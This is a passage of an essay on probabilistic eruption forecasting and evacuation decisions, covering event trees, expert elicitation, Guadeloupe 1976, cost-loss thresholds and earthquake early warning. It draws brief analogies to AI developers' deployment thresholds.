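Marzocchi and Woo call their own values "purely indicative", and errors in the chain multiply. If each of the first three values is half what it should be, the result is an eighth of the correct value. But the tree shows people which number they disagree about. Two scientists who put the chance of an eruption at 2% and 20% may agree on everything except how likely magma is to be the cause.

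### Combining past records with new readings

A Bayesian event tree replaces the single value at each branch with a range of plausible values, and updates the range as evidence comes in. *Short-Term Eruption Forecasting for Crisis Decision-Support in the Auckland Volcanic Field* (2022) sets one up with BET_EF, a widely used program. Each branch can draw on prior beliefs from theory or expert opinion, on records of past activity, and on current monitoring.

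Whoever sets up the tree must weight each prior belief as equivalent to some number of observations. As a simplified example, suppose experts think that magma causes 20% of unrest at a volcano, and they give that belief the weight of ten past episodes, 2 of them magmatic. If the volcano's records then show 6 magmatic episodes out of 10, the combined estimate is 8 out of 20, or 40%. If the experts had given their belief the weight of only one episode, the estimate would be 56%, much closer to the 60% in the records.

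Monitoring thresholds in these trees can be gradual. For example, scientists might decide that three long-period earthquakes (a low-frequency type) are possibly abnormal and eight are clearly abnormal. Three or fewer would score 0, eight or more would score 1, and five would score 0.4 if the score rises in a straight line. The scientists give each kind of reading a weight and add up the weighted scores to get a total, Z. BET_EF converts Z into an average probability for the branch with the formula P = 1 − a·e^(−bZ). Here 1 − a is the probability when no reading is abnormal, and b controls how quickly the probability rises as Z increases.

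With a at 0.75 and b at 1, the midpoints of the program's starting ranges, the probability is 25% when Z is 0, 72% when Z is 1 and 90% when Z is 2. If the earthquake count is the only evidence, a sixth earthquake raises the probability from 50% to 59%, whereas with a sharp threshold at six it would change the answer from no to yes. At the first branch, however, one clearly abnormal reading is enough for the program to treat unrest as certain.

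The Auckland researchers found a problem with how the program estimates the location of an eruption. By default, it gives equal weight to the prior map of likely vents and to current monitoring, so even when earthquakes cluster under one suburb, it still spreads probability across the rest of the city. With a cost-benefit rule for evacuation, this produced evacuation zones extending well beyond the area showing any activity. The prior map is useful before a crisis, but in a volcanic field where each eruption tends to open a new vent, it should count for less as the readings become clearer.

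They also found that a newer version of the software was no longer properly Bayesian because it used single values of a and b where the original used ranges. They corrected the code before running their tests.

### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Nobody has observed unrest in the Auckland volcanic field, so the probabilities have to come from theory, similar volcanoes or people's judgement. This is probably the closest volcanic case to an AI ability that no model has yet shown.

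Structured expert judgement is a set of procedures for getting usable numbers from experts who are unsure. The experts discuss the evidence together, then each privately gives a best estimate and a range, and a facilitator combines the answers by a fixed rule. *Structured elicitation of expert judgement for probabilistic hazard and risk assessment* (Aspinall, 2006) describes a version called Cooke's method, which scientists adapted for the eruption on Montserrat. In this version, the experts also answer test questions to which the organisers know the answers. Experts get more weight if their ranges are narrow but still contain the true answer about as often as they should.

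The method relies on proper scoring rules, which give people their best expected score when they state what they believe. The simplest is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes the chance is 30% and says so can expect a score of 0.21. If the same person says 10% to avoid causing alarm, the expected score worsens to 0.25.

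Hincks and colleagues write that in a crisis, a well-targeted session takes about an hour, and the results are available an hour later.

The Auckland researchers chose a consensus workshop instead because they had few specialists on each topic and feared that a formal survey of such a close-knit community would give scattered or biased answers. Those concerns are fair, but a group discussion does not remove a bias that everyone shares, and it can hide disagreement that private answers would reveal.

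### A score for unrest without a forecast

New Zealand's Volcanic Unrest Index rates a volcano's unrest, but its ratings do not correspond to particular probabilities of an eruption. Scientists use a worksheet to rate ten kinds of observation, including earthquakes, ground movement and gas, and combine them into one rating. According to Discover, the scale runs from 0 for no unrest to 4 for heightened unrest. Scientists can adjust the worksheet to each volcano, so a 3 means moderate unrest for that volcano.

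The index still helps with forecasting because it gives scientists the consistent definition of unrest they need to count episodes. In her doctoral thesis, *Communicating the status of volcanic activity in New Zealand* (2014), Potter used it to identify 16 episodes at the Taupō volcano between 1872 and 2011, many more than anyone had recognised before. Half lasted less than about five months. Sixteen episodes in 139 years is about 0.01 a month, which could serve as the first branch of an event tree. Finding forgotten episodes also helps with the later branches, because it offsets some of the records' bias towards unrest that ended in eruption.

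### Guadeloupe in 1976

The 1976 evacuation of Guadeloupe shows what can happen when scientists have strong opinions but no agreed way to combine their evidence. Instruments at La Soufrière normally recorded about 15 small earthquakes a month, but by June 1976 the rate was 45 times that. On 8 July a steam explosion opened a long fracture, and about 25,000 people fled without waiting for an order. Haroun Tazieff, who ran the volcano observatories for a Paris institute, said that no magma was involved and that there would be clear signs before a deadly eruption, but other scientists disagreed.

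On 10 August Tomblin, a visiting expert from Trinidad, put the chance that magma was present at 0.25, and the chance of a large eruption if magma was present at 0.5. These two estimates form a small event tree, which gives a 1 in 8 chance of a large eruption.

Within three days, analysts reported that 40% of an ash sample was fresh volcanic glass, which would mean that new magma was near the surface. On 15 August three leading scientists, including Tomblin, called for an evacuation, and the prefect, the French government's representative, ordered about 73,000 people to leave. The next day he put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000.

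The glass report justified raising Tomblin's estimate, but not to near certainty. Suppose analysts report fresh glass 80% of the time when magma is rising and 20% of the time when it is not. The report then raises the chance that magma is present from 25% to 57%, and the chance of a large eruption from 12.5% to about 29%. If analysts instead mistake old glass for fresh half the time, the chance of a large eruption rises only to about 17%.

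The report was wrong. In September a team from Los Alamos found no fresh glass in ash from the July explosion, and researchers later traced the fragments to deposits from an eruption in about 1530. In November an international committee endorsed the August evacuation but judged that people could return. The volcano produced 26 steam explosions in all and no magmatic eruption.

Hincks and colleagues reconstructed the probabilities with a Bayesian belief network, which links hidden causes such as rising magma to the signs they tend to produce. From the signs seen on a given date, the program estimates the likely causes and then the chance of an eruption within three months. Seven volcanologists provided the probabilities for these links at a two-day meeting in 2007. Their answers counted equally, and the program ran the network 10,000 times so that the result reflected their uncertainty.

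The estimated chance of a magmatic eruption was almost certainly below 1% until early July 1976, and about 30% from 9 July. For 31 August, the network gave an average probability of 50% for no eruption and about 40% for a magmatic eruption or blast. Hincks and colleagues conclude that the decision to evacuate was "rational and defensible", and that some scientists on both sides were more certain than the evidence justified.

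Their conclusion seems right, although 40% is not the best figure for judging the decision, because it applies to a date two weeks after the evacuation and partly reflects the mistaken glass report. The estimate for 13 August was slightly below the early July estimate of 30%. That is still a high chance of an eruption that could have killed thousands of people, but whether it justifies an evacuation also depends on the cost.

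The reconstruction did less well as a forecast. A series of steam explosions followed 31 August, nine of them within three months, but the network had given a steam-driven eruption only about a 10% chance. It took no account of the explosions that had already happened, which Hincks and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. They also accept that some of their probabilities may be too high, and that the experts could not entirely set aside what they had learned since 1976. The experts were very unsure even about how often magma normally intrudes beneath the volcano, with a combined range from once in 3,300 years to three times a year.

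Boichu and colleagues later modelled the volcano's gases, and their results support the idea that magma rose to a shallow depth and stopped there. If so, the scientists who suspected magma were right about the cause, even though the eruption they feared didn't happen.

*Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2015) attributes the bitterness of the dispute partly to a few experts with strong opinions who argued in public over competing "truths". Some people still think the evacuation was unnecessary, and many believe that much of the risk assessment was exaggerated for political reasons. A published probability of 30% might not have changed their minds, but it would have shown them in advance that the most likely outcome was no major eruption.

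### How well the forecasts have done

Scientists have tried BET_EF in emergency exercises for Vesuvius, Auckland and Cotopaxi in Ecuador, and on past activity at Etna, Campi Flegrei and Vesuvius. According to the Auckland researchers, its probabilities fitted both the timing and location of the real or simulated eruptions and the scientists' own judgement. Their updated version also estimated the chance of eruption well in eight invented scenarios.

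I would not read much into this, because the volcanologists who write the scenarios are likely to have the same ideas about how volcanoes behave as the people who set up the tree. All eight Auckland scenarios ended in an eruption, so they could not show how often the tree would raise a false alarm. An exercise in Dominica did show that officials need to get used to probabilities before a crisis to trust them during one.

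Montserrat provides a better test because scientists there made forecasts during a real eruption and later scored them. Aspinall and Wadge (2015), in *Risk assessment case history*, describe a panel that met about every six months to estimate the chances of events such as a large collapse of the lava dome, usually over the following year. They checked 110 of these probabilities against what happened. Of the 75 that concerned threats to life, 83% had a better Brier score than an uninformed baseline.

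That shows skill but not calibration. A panel is calibrated if events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Suppose the baseline is 50% and a panel gives a 60% chance to each of a series of events, nearly all of which happen. The panel beats the baseline almost every time, but its probabilities are far too low. Aspinall and Wadge were also assessing a process they had taken part in.

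Calibration is easy to measure if there are enough forecasts. *Physics-Aware Machine Learning for Seismic and Volcanic Signal Interpretation* (2026) describes a standard method for programs that classify volcanic signals. You group the predictions by stated confidence, compare each group's confidence with how often it was right, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The same method works for eruption forecasts. Suppose an eruption follows 8 of the 50 forecasts that gave a 10% chance and 20 of the 50 that gave a 60% chance. The gaps are 6 and 20 percentage points, so the average error is 13 points. A rule such as "act above 50%" would then lead people to act when the real chance is 40%.

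A single volcano rarely provides enough cases to check whether forecasts are calibrated. If scientists give ten separate 10% forecasts, there is a 35% chance that no eruption follows any of them, even if the forecasts are right. If the true chance were only 3% each time, that probability would be 74%. Ten quiet outcomes are therefore weak evidence that the forecasts were too high.

A single score can also hide where a forecast went wrong. The US National Academies answer "yes and no" to whether scientists successfully forecast the 1980 eruption of Mount St. Helens. Months of unrest had put scientists on alert, but they did not foresee when the blast would come or that it would go sideways. With an event tree, scientists could score their forecast of whether the volcano would erupt separately from their forecasts of the eruption's timing and direction.

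The *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment* (2025) describes a method for forecasting when an undersea volcano off the coast of Oregon will next erupt. The method fits a curve to at least 210 days of monitoring data and uses several statistical techniques to estimate a range of likely dates. The researchers also repeat the calculation without the latest data to see how much the forecast depends on them, and they call the method an "evolving framework". Publishing a method before the outcome is known makes it harder to adjust the forecast afterwards. But one eruption will provide only one result, so checking calibration will require forecasts for many volcanoes, including those where the unrest dies away without an eruption.

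## Choosing the probability and the moment to act

Whether a 30% chance of eruption justifies an evacuation depends on what the evacuation costs and how many deaths it would prevent. The cost-loss rule uses these two quantities to set an action threshold, the probability above which a protective measure is worth its cost.

Suppose a measure costs C whether or not the harmful event comes, and prevents a loss of L if it does. People who protect themselves pay C for certain. People who don't will lose L with probability P, an average loss of P × L. Protection is cheaper on average when P × L is greater than C, or

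P > C/L

For example, a farmer who can spend €500 to save a €10,000 crop from frost should do so whenever the chance of frost is above 5%. If a measure costs more than it could save, C/L is above 1 and no probability justifies it.

P has to refer to a stated period, because a 10% chance of eruption this week is far more alarming than a 10% chance this year. Doyle, McClure and colleagues asked participants whether to evacuate an imaginary town after an eruption forecast, and many misunderstood how the probability related to the time window. Of two versions of the forecast, the one in which an eruption was less likely led more people to choose to evacuate.

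### Vesuvius and Campi Flegrei

Woo (2008), in *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions*, adapted the rule to evacuations. If N people leave and each loses R on average, the cost is N × R. If a share E of them would otherwise have died in the eruption, and the authorities are willing to pay V to save a life, the loss prevented is N × E × V. The number of people cancels out, which leaves

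C/L = (R/V)/E

Marzocchi and Woo worked this out for the red zone around Vesuvius, the area that the authorities plan to evacuate before an eruption.

| Term | Meaning | Value for Vesuvius |
|---|---|---|
| R | Average economic loss per person from a three-month evacuation | €8,000 |
| V | What the authorities are willing to pay to save one life | €800,000 |
| E | Share of people at risk who would owe their lives to the evacuation if the volcano erupted | 0.10 |

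R is about what the average Italian produces in three months. V comes from a scheme that offered families €30,000, or about €8,600 a person, to move out of the red zone. Marzocchi and Woo put a resident's chance of dying in an eruption at about 1% over 40 years, so the scheme was in effect offering €860,000 per life saved. They rounded this figure down. For E, they used simulations in which a pyroclastic flow covers 10–20% of the surrounding area, and allowed for some people not getting out in time.

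R/V is 0.01, and dividing it by 0.10 gives an action threshold of 10%. At exactly that probability, nine evacuations in ten would be false alarms. Ten evacuations would cost €80,000 per resident, and the one followed by an eruption would save a tenth of a life per resident, also worth €80,000.

*Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation* (Marzocchi and Woo, 2007) had already applied the method to an emergency exercise for Vesuvius. Many scientists would hesitate to recommend evacuation at a 10% chance of eruption, because they want to be sure of their conclusions and do not want to be blamed for a false alarm, but someone living on the slopes might find even 5% intolerable.

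For Campi Flegrei, Marzocchi and Woo applied the rule to each 1 km square in their event tree, so P is the chance that a pyroclastic flow reaches that square. They assumed a flow would kill everyone still there, so E is about 1 and the threshold is 1%.

This is no more cautious than the 10% threshold at Vesuvius. Rearranging the formula gives P × E > R/V, so in both places people should leave when staying would give them more than a 1% chance of dying. At Vesuvius, the 1% is a 10% probability of eruption times a 10% probability that evacuation saves a given person's life if the volcano erupts.

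Setting a threshold for each square can delay evacuation, because uncertainty about where the vent will open spreads the probability over many squares. Marzocchi and Woo think this justifies waiting longer. But *Probabilistic-Numerical assessment of pyroclastic current hazard at Campi Flegrei and Naples city* (2016) warns that scientists may not be able to locate the vent until shortly before the eruption, which could come with little warning. It recommends evacuating early in the alert. The 1% rule is safe only if the location becomes clear while people still have time to leave.

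The method can also rule out an evacuation. At Vesuvius, only a larger eruption would threaten the yellow zone, which surrounds the red zone. About one eruption in ten would be that large, so even if an eruption were certain, the chance of a large one would be only 10%. Evacuating the yellow zone could be worthwhile only if more than 10% of its residents would owe their lives to the evacuation, which Marzocchi and Woo think unlikely. Monitoring gives little idea of an eruption's size beforehand, so officials could not count on later readings to correct that judgement.

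### One volcano, many action thresholds

A measure that costs less than evacuation can be worthwhile at a much lower probability. Marzocchi and Woo suggest putting emergency services on alert, requisitioning buses and shutting down some safety-critical systems while the chance of eruption is still low. The table uses their values for evacuating all residents and invented figures for the other measures.

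| Measure | Cost per resident moved or protected | Average loss prevented per resident if the volcano erupts | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put emergency services on alert | €4 | €800 | 0.5% |
| Requisition buses and open shelters | €80 | €4,000 | 2% |
| Evacuate frail residents | €8,000 | €160,000 | 5% |
| Evacuate everyone | €8,000 | €80,000 | 10% |

Frail residents should leave earlier because heart and breathing problems make an eruption more likely to kill them. The table assumes that evacuation would save twice as large a share of them, which halves the threshold. If moving them also costs more, the threshold will fall by less. Visitors should also leave early because they have homes and jobs elsewhere and lose little by going.

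The four thresholds are a reason to use graded alert levels, with one level for each measure, because a yes-or-no warning can match only one threshold. An AI developer could similarly monitor users more closely when the probability that a model has a dangerous ability is still low, and withhold the model only when that probability is higher.

People with the same options should act at different probabilities if they stand to lose different amounts. Harvey, Western and colleagues (2022), in *Can Decision Theory Help End-Users Take the Appropriate Action in an Emergency?*, ran 1,000 simulations of the ash cloud from Raikoke, a Russian volcano that erupted in June 2019. They considered four responses for an airline: fly as normal, carry extra fuel and check the engines on arrival, take another route, or cancel. For each of three sets of hypothetical losses, they chose the response with the lowest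 average loss at each place. The areas to avoid changed considerably with the losses, although the ash probabilities were the same.

In one set of costs, flying as normal into heavy ash costs ten times as much as cancelling a flight when there is no dangerous ash. If those were the only possible mistakes, an airline should cancel once the chance of heavy ash passes 1 in 11. If both mistakes cost the same, it should cancel only once the chance passes 1 in 2. An alert level that suits one airline may therefore be wrong for another, which is a reason to publish the probability as well.

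### How long people take to leave

An evacuation saves only those who get out before the eruption. Marzocchi and Woo use U(d) for the share of people still in the danger area d days after the call to leave. U falls as people go, but some leave late or not at all because they are frail, fear looting, distrust the scientists or put their faith in religion. If F is the share of the population that the eruption would kill with no evacuation, then

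E = (1 − U) × F

So lower compliance after earlier false alarms would raise U and, with it, the action threshold.

How many days people have depends on how the probability rises. Marzocchi and Woo describe three patterns, the first two typical of closed-vent volcanoes and the third of open-vent ones. The figures below are invented.

| How the probability of eruption rises | Chance of this pattern | Days between call and eruption | Share still there |
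|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 50% | 10 | 5% |
| In large steps, as instruments detect magma and then its movement towards the surface | 30% | 4 | 20% |
| Suddenly, in the last few days | 20% | 1 | 70% |

Weighting each share by the chance of its pattern gives an average U of 22.5%. If F is 0.15, E is about 0.12 and the action threshold is 8.6%. If the volcano always followed the sudden pattern, E would be 0.045 and the threshold would rise to 22%.

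An evacuation needs a higher probability to justify it when people have less time, because a late evacuation costs as much as an early one but saves fewer lives. However, the lead time also depends on the threshold. Officials who act at 5% instead of 10% may gain several days, which lowers U and makes the evacuation more worthwhile. Planners therefore need to work out the threshold and the lead time together.

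Bonadonna, Asgary and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the effectiveness and the economic impact of evacuation*, estimated U for the Italian island of Vulcano by simulating the movements of individual people. In the tourist season, 4% of people would still be on the island after about six hours if everyone left at once, compared with 14% if areas left in turn. Moving frail people days ahead may be sensible, but once everyone has to go, staging the departure could lead to deaths on an island like this.

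They also found that the cost of evacuating depends heavily on the season. An evacuation lasting three to six months would cost the island's tourism industry 78–88% of its annual turnover if it began in June, but only 2–7% if it began in November. Because far more people need protection in summer, the cost-loss ratio may vary less than the cost.

### Act now or wait for the next bulletin

When the probability of eruption has just passed the action threshold, officials may still want to wait for the next scientific bulletin in case the threat has peaked. Marzocchi and Woo compare the two ways this choice could go wrong.

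If people leave now and the threat then falls, the evacuation was unnecessary. The average cost of this mistake is the probability of a fall times C. If officials wait and the threat rises, fewer people will get out in time. Let U(now) be the share still there at the eruption if the evacuation starts now, and U(next) the share if it starts at the next bulletin. The average cost of waiting is the probability of a rise times [U(next) − U(now)] times L. The evacuation should start now if waiting costs more, which simplifies to

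U(next) − U(now) > O × C/L

where O is the odds that the threat will fall, meaning the probability of a fall divided by the probability of a rise. The next table applies this to three invented cases, all with the Vesuvius cost-loss ratio of 10%.

| | Clear roads, threat equally likely to rise or fall | Clear roads, 80% chance that the threat rises | Gridlock, threat equally likely to rise or fall |
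|---|---|---|---|
| U(now) | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| U(next) | 9% | 9% | 40% |
| Difference | 4 points | 4 points | 25 points |
| O × C/L | 10% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Decision | Wait | Leave now | Leave now |

Marzocchi and Woo think traffic around Naples could easily come to a standstill, so they would usually advise leaving as soon as the probability reaches the threshold.

The waiting rule has two weaknesses, one that favours leaving too early and one that favours waiting too long. The first is that it treats a rising threat as if an eruption were sure to follow. On that assumption, waiting in the gridlock case costs an average of €10,000 per resident, compared with €4,000 for leaving now. But if only three in ten such rises led to an eruption, waiting would cost an average of €3,000 and would be the better choice.

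The rule also treats any fall in the threat as proof that the evacuation was unnecessary, even if the probability only drops from 40% to 35%. This can make waiting look better than it is, especially when bulletins are frequent. If each hour's delay leaves another 1% of people behind, officials with hourly bulletins and even odds would wait every time, and after a day another 24% of people would be stuck. Counting only falls that take the probability back below the action threshold would mostly solve this.

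An AI developer faces a similar choice when deciding whether to repeat a test that gave a worrying result before acting on it. How much harm the delay could do depends on how widely the model is already used and how quickly the developer could withdraw it.

### What changed the answer in Auckland

In 2012, Sandri and colleagues calculated a threshold of 1.43% for Auckland. They assumed a six-month evacuation costing $21,500 a person, a value of $3 million per life, and an E of 0.5. *Short-Term Eruption Forecasting for Crisis Decision-Support in the Auckland Volcanic Field* applied this threshold to invented crises, using the chance of an eruption within 5 km of each place as its P. In almost every crisis, some part of the city already qualified for evacuation after the first day of unrest.

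The program always gave the prior vent map half the weight, so the map alone implied a 4.7% chance that an eruption, if it came, would be within 5 km of any given place. Once the chance of an eruption somewhere in the field reached 31%, every place in the field qualified, because 4.7% times 31% is just over the 1.43% threshold.

Wild, Bebbington and colleagues (2023), in *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support*, replaced the 5 km circle with the probability that the eruption would kill someone at a given place, which falls with distance from the vent. They also increased the weight given to current earthquakes from, for example, 10% to 90% as their number grew. They then calculated four thresholds, one for each combination of two evacuation lengths and two values of life.

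| Value of life | Three-month evacuation | One-month evacuation |
|---|---|---|
| NZ$4.46 million, from the Ministry of Transport | 0.83% | 0.28% |
| NZ$1.8 million, or 25 times annual output per person | 2.05% | 0.68% |

The highest threshold is more than seven times the lowest, although the volcano and the city are the same. In an invented 15-day crisis, the new method with a threshold of 0.83% first called for an evacuation ten days before the eruption. The evacuation zones were smaller than under the old method and stayed around the earthquakes.

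When Wild and colleagues went back to equal weights, the evacuation zones again spread away from the earthquakes at the three lower thresholds, but not at 2.05%. Low thresholds are more sensitive to errors in small probabilities. An AI threshold at, say, a 0.1% chance of catastrophe would have the same problem, because testers would need to tell 0.1% from 0.01%.

Their choice of E is questionable. They set it at 0.65 because surveys suggested that 35% of people would leave before any order. But those people would bear most of the cost of leaving even without an order, so it makes little sense to count them in the cost of the order. Excluding them would lower the threshold from 0.83% to 0.54%.

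The calculation also ignores how long the evacuation takes, although Wild and colleagues allow people 36 hours to prepare before they travel. Their invented crisis left enough time, but a faster one might not. The invented crisis was also their only test case and, like the earlier Auckland scenarios, it ended in an eruption.

### The price of a life

The cost-loss rule puts a price on human life, which Wild and colleagues note conflicts with Kantian ethics, in which people are ends in themselves. The usual reply is that any limit on evacuation implies a price, even if no one states it. Wild and colleagues calculated the prices implied by different ways of drawing the evacuation zone on the day before the eruption. Auckland's contingency plan calls for a 5 km margin around the area where the vent might open. The plan implies a price of about NZ$113 million per life if that area has a 95% chance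 of containing the vent, and NZ$3.3 million if it has a 50% chance.

This is a good reply to the objection that the rule introduces a price on life, but it doesn't show what the price should be. A fair price is hard to define even within one country. Output per person is NZ$72,000 a year in Auckland and NZ$57,000 in Waikato, another volcanic region. With a single national value of life, evacuating someone from Waikato appears to cost less because less output is lost, so people there would leave at a lower probability. Making the value of life proportional to local income would equalise the thresholds, but it would value a life in Waikato less than one in Auckland.

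Following the rule also means accepting that some people will die outside the evacuation zone. With the 10% to 90% weighting, Wild and colleagues put the expected number at about 300 to 1,800 on the day before the eruption, depending on the zone. They doubt that this would be legally or politically acceptable in New Zealand. Officials could reduce the number by lowering the threshold, but only a zone covering every possible vent and its surroundings would bring it close to zero.

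### Losses that do not fit an average

The rule gives the lowest average loss over many decisions, but a city may face this decision only once in a century. Some safety regulators instead set a limit on how often accidents may kill a given number of people. Marzocchi and Woo object that there is no clear basis for choosing that limit and that it can lead to inconsistent decisions. They favour averages, which can still give extra weight to disasters. If society considers the loss of a whole town three times as bad as the same number of separate deaths, L triples and the Vesuvius threshold falls from 10% to 3.3%.

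Some losses have no market price, such as the break-up of a community or the measles outbreak in an evacuation centre after Pinatubo erupted in 1991. If planners leave these harms of evacuation out of their calculation, they will set the action threshold too low. They will set it too high if they leave out the injuries that an evacuation would prevent.

The threshold is harder to set when nobody knows how large the loss might be. Dudley, Pérez and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Benefit-Cost Analysis for Uncertain Futures*, discuss policy problems that may cause irreversible change and need a worldwide response. Suppose a precaution costs €1 billion and the loss could be anything from €100 billion to €100 trillion. The threshold is then between 1% and 0.001%. If the probability of harm is 5%, the precaution is worthwhile for any loss in that range, but at 0.1% the answer depends on how large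 the loss would be.

An alternative is to set a fixed limit on risk without calculating costs. In New Zealand and Australia, guidance for land-use planning treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable. Wild and colleagues point out that using this figure would produce larger evacuation zones than any of their four thresholds. A fixed limit avoids putting a price on lives, but people still have to agree on the limit, and it could lead to very costly evacuations.

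### When experts disagree about the probability

Experts may not agree on the probability the rule requires, but they only need to agree on whether it is above the threshold. If their estimates range from 2% to 20%, the disagreement matters at a threshold of 10% but not at 1%, because every estimate is above 1%.

The evacuation of Guadeloupe and the economic rescue that followed cost about $12,000 per evacuee in today's money. Suppose the evacuation would have saved one evacuee in ten if a major eruption had come. At the 30% chance that Hincks and colleagues later estimated for early July, evacuating was worthwhile if a life is worth more than about $400,000. At Tomblin's 1 in 8, that threshold rises to about $1 million, well below the value of a life that many wealthy countries use. Someone who agreed with Tazieff that no magma was involved might have put the chance at 1%, which raises the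 threshold to $12 million. The decision to evacuate therefore depended on whether Tazieff was right, but probably not on whether the chance was 1 in 8 or 30%.

In *Stochastic Modeling of Past Volcanic Crises*, Woo recommends analysing what else might have happened in past crises, as well as what did. Such an analysis still relies on the same kind of disputed probabilities.

### When one group pays and another is protected

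*The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (2019) uses a game-theory model with separate costs for the authority that orders an evacuation and the person who has to leave, so the two may have different thresholds for acting. Wild and colleagues raise a similar problem in adventure tourism, where one party often bears the cost of cancelling a trip and another bears the loss if something goes wrong.

For example, suppose cancelling a trip to a volcanic crater costs NZ$500 per visitor, and an eruption would kill half the visitors there. With a life valued at NZ$4.46 million, the trip should be cancelled if the chance of an eruption during the visit is above about 1 in 4,500. A tour operator that paid the full cost of cancelling but bore only a twentieth of the loss from an eruption would save money by running trips until the chance reached about 1 in 220. AI developers have a similar incentive if they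 lose revenue by delaying a model while most of the harm from its misuse would fall on other people.

Paying evacuees can bring their threshold closer to society's, but it does not make the evacuation cheaper overall. Marzocchi and Woo argue that food rations or living allowances lower the threshold by reducing the cost to evacuees. Wild and colleagues add NZ$100 a day to the cost of evacuation for evacuees who need housing support, which raises the threshold. An allowance moves money from taxpayers to evacuees, so it should leave society's threshold unchanged, while extra housing uses real resources and should raise it.

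Including every economic cost in the decision to evacuate can also be unfair. Auckland's port contributes NZ$1.4 billion a year to the economy. If the cost of closing it counted against evacuating the people nearby, they would have to accept a higher risk than other residents before anyone told them to leave. Wild and colleagues question whether that would be fair.

Marzocchi and Woo defend the method mainly because it lets officials set the rules, and others examine them, while the volcano is quiet. After a false alarm, an inquiry could check the probability, the costs and the threshold separately. The method would not settle how much a life is worth or who should pay, but people could argue about both before an emergency.

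## Earthquake early warning and triggers set below the damage level

Earthquake early warning leaves no time to wait for the next bulletin, so software sends alerts without human review, using a threshold chosen in advance. Seismologists have found that most users do better with a threshold far below the critical level, the shaking at which damage begins.

### How software makes an alert

An earthquake sends out fast, weak P-waves and slower S-waves, which usually bring the strong shaking. About 70 km from the source, the P-waves arrive after roughly 12 seconds and the S-waves after 20. An alert sent five seconds after the earthquake starts could therefore give people there up to 15 seconds of warning.

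ShakeAlert, the public system for the US West Coast, uses several algorithms. Marcou, Lux and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, describe one called EPIC, which works as follows:

1. A station triggers when the ground suddenly moves much more than it did in the recent past.
2. Once triggers from at least four stations fit a single earthquake, EPIC estimates where it began.
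3. It estimates the magnitude from up to four seconds of P-waves at each station.
4. A formula converts magnitude and distance into the shaking to expect at each place.
5. People get an alert if the expected shaking where they are passes the threshold.

EPIC can revise its estimates every second, and the alert area grows if the magnitude does.

Seismologists often measure shaking as a percentage of g, the acceleration due to gravity. About 2%g is light shaking, and moderate damage begins at about 20%g. On the Modified Mercalli Intensity (MMI) scale, which describes the effects of shaking, these are levels 4 and 7.

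### Why a perfect system would miss most damaging earthquakes

Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, asked how accurate early warning could ever be. They imagined a system that has the correct final size and extent of an earthquake the moment it starts and always calculates the correct median shaking for such an earthquake at each distance.

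The only uncertainty they kept was the natural scatter in shaking. Two earthquakes of the same magnitude, at the same distance, can shake a place very differently depending on how the fault breaks and what the waves pass through. The standard deviation is about a factor of two, so if the formula gives 10%g, the actual shaking will be between 5%g and 20%g about two times in three.

There are too few recordings of strong shaking to measure performance directly, so the researchers simulated 10 million earthquakes of magnitude 4 to 8 at random places in California, drawing the actual shaking in each from the spread seen in real recordings. They assumed a user who suffers damage when actual shaking exceeds 20%g and gets an alert whenever expected shaking exceeds 20%g.

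Excluding cases where the system correctly gave no alert, 63% of outcomes were missed warnings, 25% were correct alerts and 12% were false alarms. The system warned this user of only 28% of damaging earthquakes, even though it had complete information about each earthquake except the scatter. The proportions were similar in longer simulations for San Francisco, Los Angeles, Sacramento and Bakersfield, so they don't depend much on where the faults are.

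The missed warnings come from small earthquakes. An earthquake one magnitude unit smaller is about ten times as common but shakes a given place about half as hard. Suppose that over many years a town has 10 earthquakes with an expected 30%g and 100 with an expected 15%g, which is too low to trigger an alert. With factor-of-two scatter, about 7 of the 10 larger earthquakes exceed the damage level of 20%g, which gives 7 correct alerts and 3 false alarms. About 34 of the 100 smaller ones also exceed it, and these are missed warnings. The imbalance in the full simulation was milder, at about five missed warnings for every two correct alerts. At a damage level of 2%g, missed warnings and correct alerts were almost equally common.

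### What a lower threshold buys, and for whom

Minson and colleagues then kept the damage level at 20%g and moved the alert threshold. They measured the benefit as the share of preventable losses that a user saves after paying for every protective action, including the unnecessary ones. Their formula can be written as

saving = H × [1 − (C/L)/(1 − F)]

where H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm ratio and C/L is the cost-loss ratio. The table applies it to three users. Minson and colleagues give the 28% and 80% savings in the fourth column, and the other savings follow from the formula, as does the 84%.

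| Alert threshold | Damaging earthquakes with an alert | Alerts that are false | Saving if the loss is 100 times the cost | 5 times | 2 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48.6%g | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 20%g | 28% | 31% | 28% | 20% | 8% |
| 8.2%g | 73% | 70% | 71% | 24% | −49% |
| 6.4%g | 84% | 79% | 80% | 4% | −116% |

Someone who gets under a desk loses a few seconds but may avoid being hit by a falling bookcase, which would do far more harm. The lowest threshold in the table is best for this person, even though four in five alerts are unnecessary. Train operators can also slow down and then resume service if nothing happens. A print shop that pays $200 to stop its presses and avoid a $1,000 jam gains much less, and does worse with a threshold of 6.4%g than with one of 8.2%g. An emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor costs more than $250 million, so early warning may not suit nuclear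 plants.

Minson and colleagues' cost formula supports a threshold well below the damage level only when acting costs much less than the loss it would prevent, although they expected such a threshold to be best even for users with little tolerance for false alarms. The formula leads to the usual cost-loss rule, under which the person under the desk should act at a 1% chance of damage, or an expected 4%g, and the printer at 20%, or about 11%g. If the loss is only twice the cost, the best threshold is the damage level itself, and if the loss is less than twice the cost, the best threshold is above it.

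A real system makes further errors. For a magnitude 6 earthquake 20 km away, an error of up to half a magnitude unit in either direction can put the expected shaking anywhere from below 4%g to above 10%g. The benefits in the table are therefore upper limits, and they also assume that every alert arrives in time.

### Waiting for certainty uses up the warning

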